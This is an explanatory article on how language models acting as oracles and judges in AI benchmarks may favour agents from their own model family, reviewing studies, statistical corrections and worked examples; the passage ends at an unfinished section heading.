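# Oracle-family and judge-family effects in AI evaluations

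## The three roles a language model can play in an evaluation

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, for instance by writing and running code or operating other software. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In many benchmarks, other language models take part in the evaluation. One model, the oracle, answers the agent's questions during the task, as a client or colleague would in a real project. Another, the judge, grades the finished work.

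The model acting as oracle or judge often has the same developer as the agent. A GPT model may answer questions for a GPT agent, or a Claude model may grade a Claude agent alongside agents from other developers. The agent's score can then depend on the shared developer as well as on the agent's ability. A judge-family effect is the credit a judge gives agents of its own family beyond what their quality and the judge's general strictness explain. An oracle-family effect is the benefit an agent gets from an oracle of its own family beyond what that oracle gives every agent.

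### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose that in one benchmark task, a town library wants a reminder letter for borrowers and a program that lists the overdue books in its loan records. The agent gets the records and a one-paragraph request. The request omits the length of the loan period, which can't be worked out from the records.

The agent looks through the files, notices the gap and asks how many days a borrower may keep a book. The oracle has a sheet of facts that the agent cannot see. The sheet gives the loan period as 21 days, not counting days when the library is closed. The oracle answers "21 days" and does not mention the closed days, since the agent did not ask about them. The agent writes the program and the letter and submits both. A script runs the program on twenty test cases. The program passes seventeen and fails three, all of which involve closed days. A judge reads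 the letter and gives it 80 points out of 100.

The agent is the model or system whose performance the evaluation measures. The oracle is the model or program that holds information the agent lacks and answers its questions during the task. The judge is a model that labels, scores or compares what the agent produced. Because the oracle acts before the agent delivers its work, it can change the work itself, while the judge acts afterwards and can change only the grade. In the library example, a more talkative oracle would have mentioned the closing days, and the same agent might have passed all twenty cases.

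Papers do not always use these names for the roles. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues) calls the model that answers the agents' questions a judge, because it decides whether a question deserves an answer. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "oracle" both for models that write training data and for models that grade. Readers therefore have to identify each model's role from what it does in the run. All three roles occur, for example, in the data-science benchmark in *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026), which is built from tasks with a missing detail.

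### Three kinds of oracle

Oracles differ in how much freedom they have, and the room for a family effect grows with that freedom.

The most restricted kind of oracle is a program that looks up a value. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for its problems in mathematics, logic and gene regulation. The agent sees a set of rules and some known facts, names one unknown variable per turn, and receives its value. It stops when it decides it can answer. A lookup program shares no developer with the agent and has no phrasing style of its own, so it cannot produce an oracle-family effect.

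A model restricted to a fixed set of facts has somewhat more latitude. HiL-Bench removes or obscures three to five pieces of information in each programming or database task and stores the answers in a registry. A Llama model checks whether the agent's question targets one of these gaps. If it does, the agent gets the stored answer word for word; otherwise it gets "irrelevant question". The model therefore decides which questions match, but not how the answers are worded. Elfeki and colleagues checked those decisions against human labels and found 97% precision and 91% recall, so the model rejected about one relevant question in eleven. A family effect could arise if the model more readily recognised the phrasing of another Llama model. None of the agents on the leaderboard is a Llama model, so this effect does not apply to the published scores.

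A free user simulator is an oracle that also plays a user, with goals and a manner of speaking. In *τ-bench* (2024), a customer-service benchmark, a language model reads a written scenario and improvises the customer's side of the conversation. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) adds a choice of personas, so the simulated customer can be experienced, ambiguous or confused. The simulator decides what to volunteer and when the customer is satisfied, and it may also invent facts. Chuang and colleagues put the rate of such inventions at 0.67% and found that it rose as they deleted facts from the scenario, but the judge that counted the inventions was, by default, the same GPT model that played the customer.

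A free simulator is appealing because it is realistic, but it makes failures harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because it asked the wrong question, because the reply was uninformative, or because the reply did not correspond to anything in the task. With a lookup program, only the agent's question can be at fault. I expect most oracle-family effects, if they exist, to appear in designs between these two, where the oracle's habits of reading and phrasing have some influence on the outcome.

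### Three kinds of verdict, and scoring without a model

A judge can deliver a label, a score or a choice. Chuang and colleagues have their judge label whether the agent reached the goal, failed through the simulated user's error, or failed through its own error. With such labels, a judge could favour a model from its own family by blaming the simulated user for more of that model's failures. Researchers usually measure how well two judges' labels match with a statistic such as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

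*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes the other two formats. In scoring, the judge sees one response and returns a number. In pairwise comparison, it sees two responses and returns a preference. A score can show that both agents did well, but it depends on how strict the judge is. Pairwise comparison largely removes that dependence, because even a lenient judge has to prefer one response. However, the preference can change with the order in which the responses are shown. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed judges each pair of responses in both orders, and the winner changed for 55.4% of the pairs.

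Some verdicts need no model, such as those from the test script in the library example or from a fixed metric like the share of correct predictions on held-back data. According to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), τ-bench mechanically checks that the customer database ends in exactly the right state and that the agent's messages contain certain strings of text. A judge-family effect can't change such a score, but an oracle-family effect can, because the simulated customer shapes the conversation before the script checks the database. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses this separation between simulator and scoring to replace the simulator with human users while keeping the agent and the scoring rule the same.

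A benchmark often uses a model's judgment for some results but not others. HiL-Bench runs hidden tests on the agent's code, but it also uses the Llama oracle's matching decisions to count how many of the agent's questions were relevant, which makes the oracle a judge for that number. A Claude model then sorts more than 3,600 failed runs by type of failure, and the agents studied include a Claude agent.

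### What counts as a family

A model family is a group of models that share a developer and much of their training, such as the Claude, GPT, Gemini or Qwen models. Li and colleagues define it similarly, by a common architecture and heavily overlapping training data. Either definition can be hard to apply.

The clearest example of a model family is two sizes of one release. Awuni and colleagues count the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as one family, as nearly everyone would. They are still different models, and this matters because a judge may also favour its own outputs, which is called self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates self-preference separately from a judge's favouritism towards other models in its family. No judge in the study by Awuni and colleagues grades its own text, so any favouritism they find is towards other models in the judge's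 family.

The evidence on successive versions of a model is less clear. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash write training answers, trained one copy of a small Mistral model (the "student") on each set, and had two judges, one from each family, compare the students. Their score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for the student trained on its own family's answers exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student. The score was 23.6% when the original models judged, 8.9% with close relatives (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 2.8% with older ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). The preference seems to weaken across generations, but the older models are probably also weaker judges, and cruder grading would lower the score too.

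Versions of a judge also differ in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, compared versions of a judge five times and found that strictness shifted every time, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. It makes sense to group successive versions in one family but still name the exact version, since a newer one may score the same work differently.

Defining a model's family by its developer fails when one developer fine-tunes a model on another developer's outputs. Under that definition, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers is simply a Mistral model. To test whether preferences carry over, Li and colleagues had such a model write new answers and trained a second Mistral model on them. The original judges still favoured the second model, with scores of 19.3% and 22.3% in two variants, close to the 23.6% for direct training and well above the figure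 for close relatives. These comparisons all use only one pair of judges, GPT and Gemini, and in the main experiment the pairing of GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 showed almost no effect, so the exact ordering should be treated with some caution. But a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers is still a poor choice as an "unrelated" check on GPT agents. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders can rarely rule out such a link.

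### A family effect as a difference of differences

Suppose two judges score the same work by two agents. Judge X and agent X belong to one family, and judge Y and agent Y belong to another.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 80 | 70 |
| Judge Y | 72 | 68 |

Neither the top row nor the left column is enough on its own to measure the family effect. In the top row, judge X scores its relative, agent X, 10 points above agent Y, but agent X may be better, and judge Y also scores it higher. In the left column, judge X scores agent X 8 points higher than judge Y does, but judge X also scores agent Y, to which it is unrelated, 2 points higher than judge Y does. The family effect is the difference between these two gaps, 8 − 2 = 6 points. Comparing the rows gives the same result, since agent X leads by 10 points under judge X and 4 under judge Y.

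The subtraction removes two things. One is agent quality, which raises an agent's score with both judges. The other is severity, meaning how strictly a judge grades everyone, whatever the family. A model from educational testing makes the idea exact. In the version that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits to ratings of summaries, the logarithm of the odds that a summary gets a given grade, as opposed to the grade just below, is

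$$\theta - \rho - \delta - \tau$$

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the aspect in question, and τ the height of the step between the two grades. Severity applies to labels as well. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses it for people who mark hate speech, where a severe rater is one with a high threshold for applying the label.

The twelve model judges in the essay audit differed in severity by up to 219 points on the 1,000-point scale. On a second set of essays, the spread was 15 to 33% of the score range, compared with about 1% between two trained humans. If a strict judge scores one agent and a lenient judge scores another, the difference between the two scores mostly reflects the judges' severity.

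The severity model above has no term for the pairing of a particular judge with a particular agent, so a family effect would end up among its errors. Awuni and colleagues add that term. They write the average support that judge family *j* gives candidate family *c* as

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

with μ for the overall average, *a* for the judge's generosity, *b* for the candidate's strength and γ for whatever is peculiar to the pair. A family effect is a positive γ where judge and candidate are relatives. In their design every judge compares the same pairs and hands out the same total, so generosity drops out and it is enough to compare judges on one candidate family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this shorter formula on win rates. The Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.80 points and the Llama judge by 2.63, while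 the Qwen judge was 2.78 points harsher on its relatives than the other judges were. On ordinary scores the shortcut would mislead: in the table it gives 8 instead of 6.

Even the full subtraction doesn't show how much of the favour comes from each judge. Agent X's lead under judge X is its true lead plus the extra credit judge X gives it, and its lead under judge Y is its true lead minus the extra credit judge Y gives agent Y. The 6 points are the sum of these two credits. If all 6 come from judge X, agent X's true lead is 4 points, and if all 6 come from judge Y, it is 10. A third judge, related to neither agent, would show each judge's share. If it put agent X ahead by 5, judge X would account for 5 of the 6 points and judge Y for 1.

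The 6 points may also have nothing to do with family. Judge Y may use a narrower part of the scale for every agent, so that it reports small leads between any two of them. Scores for more agents, including some unrelated to either judge, would show whether it does.

The same arithmetic works for oracles if there are at least two agents, with oracles in the rows, agents in the columns and task scores in the cells. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent in τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate was 67.8% with GPT-4o as customer, 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 71.3% with Kimi K2 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of oracle evidently matters, and the agent did not do best when GPT-4o also played the customer. But these four scores all come from one agent, so we can't tell how much of the difference is a family effect and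 how much is due to Sonnet 4.5 being an easier customer for every agent.

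## Judge-family effects and how to tell them from real quality

A Llama judge may prefer a Llama agent's reminder letter to a Qwen agent's because the letter is better. In that case the verdict is correct and is not due to the shared developer. If the letter is not better, the bias may be self-preference if the judge model wrote the letter, or favouritism towards another model in the same family if it did not.

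Much of the research measures self-preference, but when a benchmark uses one Claude model to grade another, the relevant bias is favouritism towards related models. Findings about the first don't necessarily apply to the second. In *Play Favorites*, for instance, the smallest Llama judge marked its own answers down, yet Llama judges showed no bias for or against other models in their family.

### Four families judge one another

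Awuni and colleagues used four families of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers. No judge graded its own text. The four families make six pairs per prompt, and each judge saw each pair in both orders, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

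A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, averaged over the two orders. Each judge's support therefore averages 0.5, and without the term for generosity, the model given earlier becomes

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here *b* (the candidate's strength) and γ (the pairing) are deviations from an average, so the *b*'s sum to zero, as do the γ's for each judge (row) and each candidate (column).

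The obvious test for favouritism stays within one judge's row and asks whether the judge of family *f* supports its relatives more than it supports the other three families:

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = (b_f + \gamma_{ff}) + \tfrac{1}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff}) = \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

The plus sign appears because the other three *b*'s add up to −*b<sub>f</sub>*, and the other three γ's in the row add up to −γ<sub>ff</sub>. Because the result includes the family's strength, an unbiased judge would seem to favour its relatives if they write good answers and to be hard on them if they write poor ones.

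The alternative is to stay within one column and ask whether family *f* gets more support from its own judge than from the other three:

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = (b_f + \gamma_{ff}) - (b_f - \tfrac{1}{3}\gamma_{ff}) = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

All four judges read the same answers, so the strength of those answers cancels out. Awuni and colleagues call the remainder the family's lift. The table gives both versions in percentage points. Since each judge's support for the four families totals 200 points, readers can calculate the row gap from the first column of figures alone.

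| Candidate family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Row gap (same judge, other candidates) | Lift (same candidate, other judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | 7.6 |

The Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge fair when measured by the row gap, but the two are equally biased when measured by the lift. The measures disagree because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. The families' ability has a correlation of 0.95 with the row gaps and −0.24 with the lifts. Ability here is estimated from each family's wins with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of paired contests into one strength per contestant. With four families, these correlations are only descriptive, but the algebra doesn't depend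 on them.

The average over the four families is 6.7 points either way (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4), because the *b*'s cancel. The row comparison therefore gets the overall effect right but attributes it to the wrong judges. The Llama lift is the least certain, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.0.

An average lift of 6.7 points is large by the standards of public leaderboards. When Awuni and colleagues checked AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that ranks models by a judge's preferences, the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten was 1.09 points. They point out that the two figures measure different things, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

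When a judge favours its own family, it lowers the share it gives the other families, so their own judges seem to favour them by comparison. If three judges each added 6 points to their own family's share, a fourth judge with no family bias would still show a lift of 2 points. Part of Llama's 3.4-point lift may well come from the other three judges in this way. For the same reason, Gemma's lift of 8.4 points doesn't mean that its judge adds 8.4 points to every Gemma answer.

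### Whether the relative was right

The lift shows that judges disagree along family lines, but not which of them is right. The Gemma judge might reward something Gemma models do well and the other judges overlook.

To measure quality independently of the judges, Awuni and colleagues had three researchers with graduate training in language processing label 400 pairs without knowing which model wrote what. They dropped one annotator under rules they had set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. All four judges gave usable verdicts on 248 of these pairs. In a regression on those 248, the coefficient for kinship (0 would mean no effect) was 0.370 without the human label and 0.382 with it. Awuni and colleagues conclude that controlling for an external measure of quality does not weaken the family effect.

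This is weaker evidence than it looks. Every answer enters the regression four times, once judged by its relative and three times by unrelated judges, with the same human label each time. The label is therefore uncorrelated with kinship by design, so adding it could hardly have lowered the coefficient, whatever the humans preferred. A better test would be to count which side the humans support on pairs where the relative disagrees with the other judges. Even that count would be noisy, since the two annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs.

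### Position bias and other limits

The order of the answers also affects verdicts. Suppose a judge sees a pair in both orders and picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time. Its two verdicts then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 50%. But the Gemma judge's verdicts disagreed on 78.8% of pairs and the Yi judge's on 53.4%, so random error around a stable preference can't fully explain the disagreement. A judge influenced only by position would have to pick the first answer about 88% of the time to reach Gemma's figure.

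If a judge's verdict reverses when the order is swapped, averaging the two orders scores the pair as a tie. This keeps position effects from being mistaken for favouritism, but it also discards any family preference the judge had on that pair. The average lift on pairs with consistent verdicts was 21.1 points, but this can't replace the 6.7 figure because selecting those pairs removes most of Gemma's verdicts and keeps many more of Qwen's.

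The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Across 72 variants of the analysis, the average lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Excluding the Qwen judge reduced the average from 6.7 to 3.7 points. When Awuni and colleagues ran the smaller model of each family as judge at full numerical precision on a third of the prompts, the average was 6.6 points, but the Qwen and Llama lifts were no longer individually significant. The study covers only open-ended English prompts and open-weight models that are now several generations old. It includes no GPT or Claude judge, and no code or mathematics tasks, where judgments could be checked against a correct answer.

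### Scores for single answers

When judges score one answer at a time, their severity, the term *a<sub>j</sub>*, stays in the model. Comparing judges on the same candidate then yields

$$\tfrac{4}{3}(a_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

so that a lenient judge appears to favour its relatives. The remedy is to subtract the judge's average and the candidate's average, and to add back the overall average, which would otherwise be subtracted twice:

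$$\hat{\gamma}_{jc} = P(j,c) - \bar{P}_{j} - \bar{P}_{c} + \bar{P}$$

In the earlier example with judges X and Y, judge X gave agent X 80 points. The judge's average was 75, the agent's 76 and the overall average 72.5, so the interaction is 80 − 75 − 76 + 72.5 = 1.5. Each of the other three cells has an interaction of either 1.5 or −1.5, and the absolute values of all four add up to the 6-point family effect.

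### Human scores as the measure of quality

*Play Favorites* works with single scores and takes its measure of quality from people. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models then scored the 5,364 answers on six dimensions, such as helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. Three trained raters also scored each answer. A regression then splits judge *j*'s score into parts:

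$$\text{score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + s_j[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F[\text{relative's answer}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

Here δ is the judge's severity, *S* is the average human score, β is how closely the judge follows the humans, η is an adjustment for the dimension, and ε is error. The bracketed terms apply only when the judge or another model in its family wrote the answer, so *s* measures self-preference and λ measures preference for other models in the family.

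The GPT and Claude judges favored other models in their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also showed self-preference, while the two older Claude models showed almost none. The effects are small in absolute terms, but average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and the self-preference was about as large as the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

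Unlike the four-family model, this regression has no term for the candidate's strength and relies entirely on the human score to account for it. The raters' agreement beyond chance was low, averaging 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa), although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. If GPT and Claude answers have merits that the human scores don't reflect, the regression counts those merits as bias. *Play Favorites* lists this among its limitations and reports similar results when other models' ratings replace the human scores, and after adjusting for length. A candidate term would still be worth adding. The finding of no family bias in Llama judges is reasonably consistent with Awuni and colleagues' panel, where Llama had the smallest lift.

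### Gold labels and checkable answers

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human raters with a panel of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The panel's majority verdict on each pair of answers serves as the gold label, a stand-in for the correct verdict. Self-preference is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold labels give them. The judges are Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, so the panel is not fully independent of the Gemma judges.

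The correction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B, while the Llama judge gave those same answers 50.0%. The gold labels gave them 54.5%, so the Qwen judge, if anything, underrated its own answers, even though it favored them more than the Llama judge did. Small judges did much worse. Against the same Llama model, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, exceeded the gold labels by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion version.

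Gold labels from models need checking too. On 100 pairs, human annotators gave the stronger model 63% of the wins and the panel of models gave it 66%. The two agreed on only 74 of the pairs, so the panel's labels are better for estimating averages than for deciding which verdicts were biased. Models on a panel can also share errors that averaging won't remove.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks with checkable answers, so it does not need a panel to estimate quality. The tasks are mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs that must pass tests. Eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one of the two answers is correct, a judge's vote for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful if it is wrong.

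Most of the self-preference in strong models was legitimate. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on these mathematics pairs, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases. Weaker models made this mistake less often, although many more of their answers were wrong. Having the judge write out its reasoning before giving a verdict reduced these mistakes.

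Both studies measure only self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues leave favouritism towards related models to later work, so their 86% cannot be used to estimate how a Qwen judge treats another Qwen model.

### The objection from uncertainty

A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer about half the time, and a comparison with the correct labels will count each of those votes as self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to much of the earlier work and tests it by reproducing four studies, including both by Chen and colleagues.

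One control compares how the judge votes on two answers to the same question, its own and another model's, when both lost to a reference answer. It counts as self-preference only how much more likely the judge is to vote for its own losing answer than for the other model's.

On the AlpacaEval data of Chen, Wang and colleagues, the smallest Qwen2.5 model voted for its own inferior answer with an average probability of 49.8%, only 0.2 points lower than for another model's inferior answer. A judge that guesses on every pair would produce about the same numbers. If the gold labels gave such a judge 8% of the wins, it would still give itself 50% and appear to have a self-preference of 42 points, almost exactly what Chen, Wang and colleagues reported for this model.

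Over 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty and leave 10.4% unexplained. The conference website's lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes the 89.6% as a share of reported instances. About half of the experiments still show a significant effect after the correction, so the figure can't be a share of experiments and is better read as a share of the total measured self-preference.

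The self-preference that remains after the correction is concentrated in larger models. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figure fell from 54.1% to 20.0 points in mathematics and from 62.0% to 19.3 points on multiple-choice questions. Both are still large, though the mathematics figure is based on only 20 wrong answers. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were around 20 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. The correction also weakens the evidence that written reasoning reduces self-preference, because its benefit became inconsistent and some Qwen judges favoured themselves more with it.

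One objection is that two losing answers may not be equally bad, or equally tempting. A judge that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 will accept its own wrong answer and reject another model's 58, regardless of who wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and report consistent but noisier results. Substitutes from the judge's own family could also have hidden a family effect, since a judge that favours its whole family would treat their answers much like its own. Excluding them made little difference.

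A judge that gives 50% of its votes to wrong answers is a bad choice whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the judge is guessing, it needs replacing with a more capable one, because an equally weak judge from another family would guess too. Switching to a judge from another family is the remedy when the judge favours related models.

I think the objection partly applies to the four-family panel, most of all to the Yi result. A judge that guesses or follows position gives every candidate about 50 points after averaging over both orders. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7 points, while the other judges gave it 42.1, so an indecisive judge could have produced the whole lift. The Qwen result could have the opposite explanation. Qwen wrote the strongest answers and its judge was the least affected by order, and a more discerning judge would give the strongest candidate more support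 than the others do. The Gemma result is much harder to explain away. Gemma's judge gave it 54.3 points and the other judges gave it 45.9, and guessing does not raise a below-average candidate's score above 50.

### Why a judge might favour its relatives

One proposed cause is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it, and these probabilities measure how predictable an answer is to a judge. Awuni and colleagues found that the average token was about twice as probable to the judge in a related model's answer as in an unrelated model's. Judges also gave more support to the more predictable answer of a pair. When the regression included predictability, the coefficient for kinship fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

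The 61% figure shows that familiarity and favouritism go together, but not that familiarity causes 61% of the family effect. In this type of regression, adding a variable can change the other coefficients even if that variable has no causal role. Shared training data could make a judge both better at predicting an answer and more likely to favour it. Predictable text may also be better, for instance because it is clearer. Awuni and colleagues measured only the first 400 characters of each answer, and they suggest an experiment that would vary predictability while holding quality fixed.

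The evidence on style is mixed. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. With a catchy style, the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. But rewriting may also even out differences in quality, which would make even a judge that guesses look less biased. In the four-family panel, a general measure of similarity in meaning and style did not predict support. That measure misses details such as headings, lists and hedging phrases, which a judge might respond to.

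Li and colleagues' student models provide experimental evidence that training on a relative's outputs leads to favouritism, which they call preference leakage. The two students in each comparison started out identical and trained on answers to the same 30,000 prompts, so only the source of the answers differed. The effect appeared in Qwen students as well as the Mistral students described earlier. With Qwen students, the score was 27.9% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and 21.9% for the Llama 3.3 and Gemini pair. The GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 pair again showed almost no effect, at 1.7%. All the large scores involve Gemini, but with only two judges per comparison, the design cannot show whether Gemini was the biased one.

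The effect grew stronger with the share of model-written answers in the training data, as one would expect if those answers caused it. It was also stronger on subjective questions, where a judge has more room for taste. The smallest students showed the most leakage, although larger models usually memorise more of their training data. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly learn features that recur across answers, such as format. If so, style is one way a judge's preference extends to a model that the judge did not train and that comes from a different developer.

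## Oracle-family effects and how an answering model changes the result

Grading the work again with another judge can reveal a judge-family effect but not an oracle-family effect. If a related oracle's answers help an agent write a better program, the test script will correctly give the program a higher score, and no judge can tell from the program where the improvement came from.

### Separating kinship from a good oracle

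The formula for judges also works for oracles. Let *S*(*o*,*c*) be the average score of agent *c* when oracle *o* answers its questions:

$$S(o,c) = \mu + a_o + b_c + \gamma_{oc}$$

As before, *b* is the agent's strength, but *a* is now how much the oracle helps agents in general. Every agent does better with a clear and accurate oracle, which is a general oracle effect. An oracle-family effect is a positive γ when the oracle and agent are from the same model family.

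Suppose that replacing oracle Y with oracle X raises agent X's score from 60 to 70 and agent Y's from 50 to 56. Both agents gain, so oracle X is probably the better oracle. Agent X gains 4 points more than agent Y, and only those 4 points could be a family effect. A study of agent X alone would report the full 10 points and could not divide them:

$$S(X,c) - S(Y,c) = (a_X - a_Y) + (\gamma_{Xc} - \gamma_{Yc})$$

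An agent may gain more from an oracle in the same family because it makes better use of a good oracle, not because the two are related. In *AgentClinic* (2024), one model plays a doctor and another plays the patient. A GPT-4 doctor diagnosed 52% of cases correctly with a GPT-4 patient and 48% with a GPT-3.5 patient, a gain of 4 points. A GPT-3.5 doctor diagnosed 38% correctly with the GPT-4 patient and 37% with the GPT-3.5 patient, so the GPT-4 doctor gained 3 points more. *AgentClinic* suggests that a doctor may have an advantage when the same model plays the patient, since models can recognise and prefer their own text. But its transcripts also show GPT-4 patients volunteering more symptoms, while GPT-3.5 patients tended to repeat the doctor's question. A stronger doctor may do more with the extra symptoms. Both models are also GPT models, so the comparison concerns one model paired with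 itself and not a wider family.

Chance affects comparisons between oracles more than comparisons between judges. Swapping the judge only requires regrading stored outputs, but swapping the oracle requires rerunning every task, and scores vary between runs. In the τ-bench experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, the spread over three runs was smallest when GPT-4o played both agent and customer (a standard deviation of 1.2 points, compared with 3.3 for Claude Sonnet 3.7). They suggest that closely aligned models may give more stable results. With only three runs each, however, two equally variable pairings would show a difference in spread this large about one time in four.

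### Four ways a relative could benefit

In the library example, only the oracle knows that the 21-day loan period leaves out closed days.

An oracle may better understand questions phrased by a model from its own family. Suppose an agent asks, "Does the loan run on calendar days?" An unrelated oracle might think the question is about units and answer, "Yes, 21 days." A related oracle might recognise that the agent is asking about closed days and answer, "No, days when the library is closed do not count." This mechanism is conjecture. The oracle in HiL-Bench misread some questions, but none of them came from a related agent.

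An oracle may also reveal more than the agent asked for. If the agent asks "How long is the loan period?", one oracle might answer "21 days", while another adds that closed days do not count. There is strong evidence that extra disclosure affects results in general, but not that the effect depends on model family. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people with 31 models in the role of τ-bench customer. The models gave complete information early and cooperated too readily, which made the tasks easier than they were with people. Disclosure would cause a family effect if an oracle volunteered more to agents from its own family, perhaps because they ask broad questions that invite long answers, but this is still conjecture.

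The wording of an answer can matter even when the facts are the same. For example, one oracle answers a question about how to count the loan period with "21 open days" and another with "21 days net of closures". An agent used to the second phrase will count correctly, while an agent unfamiliar with it may conclude that closures shorten the loan.

The evidence here is indirect and comes from training. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained a small Qwen agent on customer-service tasks with one of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b, as the customer. After four passes through the training tasks, each version of the agent outperformed the other when tested with its own training partner, by 3.9 points with the smaller customer and 8.8 points with the larger. The pattern did not last as training continued, and it comes from single training runs and 34 test tasks. Kinship can't explain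 it, because the agent and the customers came from different model families. A developer that trains its agents with its own models as customers could create a family effect in the same way, through practice with those models rather than kinship.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that an assistant trained with a role-playing model could do well with that model but poorly with other kinds of simulated user. An assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned for the user's role avoided this dependence and scored highest with every simulator, including ones not used in its training.

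Finally, the oracle may fill a gap in its fact sheet with a guess that an agent from the same model family shares. Suppose the agent asks, "Is a book overdue on the day it is due?" The fact sheet does not cover this, and the oracle answers, "The usual rule applies." An agent from the oracle's family may assume the same "usual rule" as the oracle.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, measured how often models make the same guesses. One model invented a concept, such as a "Peterson interaction" in physics, wrote a multiple-choice question about it and marked one of the four options as correct. Another model then answered the question in a separate session. Since the concept does not exist, random guessing would match the marked option 25% of the time. Thirteen GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama models matched it 54% of the time on average. The figure rose to 86% when the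 first model wrote a paragraph about its concept before writing the question, even though the second model never saw the paragraph.

Belonging to the same family accounts for little of this agreement. When each model's averages as questioner and as answerer are subtracted from the published results, models score about 4 points higher than expected on their own direct questions and about 1 point higher on those written by models in the same family. On questions based on a paragraph, the same few strong models did best almost regardless of which model had written the question. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may differ. But if these results carry over to oracles, replacing an oracle with one from another family would leave most shared guesses in place. A human oracle would probably share fewer, since the researchers did worse than all the models when they answered 340 of the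 questions themselves.

A shared guess can raise the score only if it also matches the scoring rule. If the library's test script counts a book as overdue only from the day after its due date, the agent will fail when it and the oracle both assume otherwise. An agent from a different model family that found "the usual rule" unclear might ask again and do better.

### One agent with several oracles

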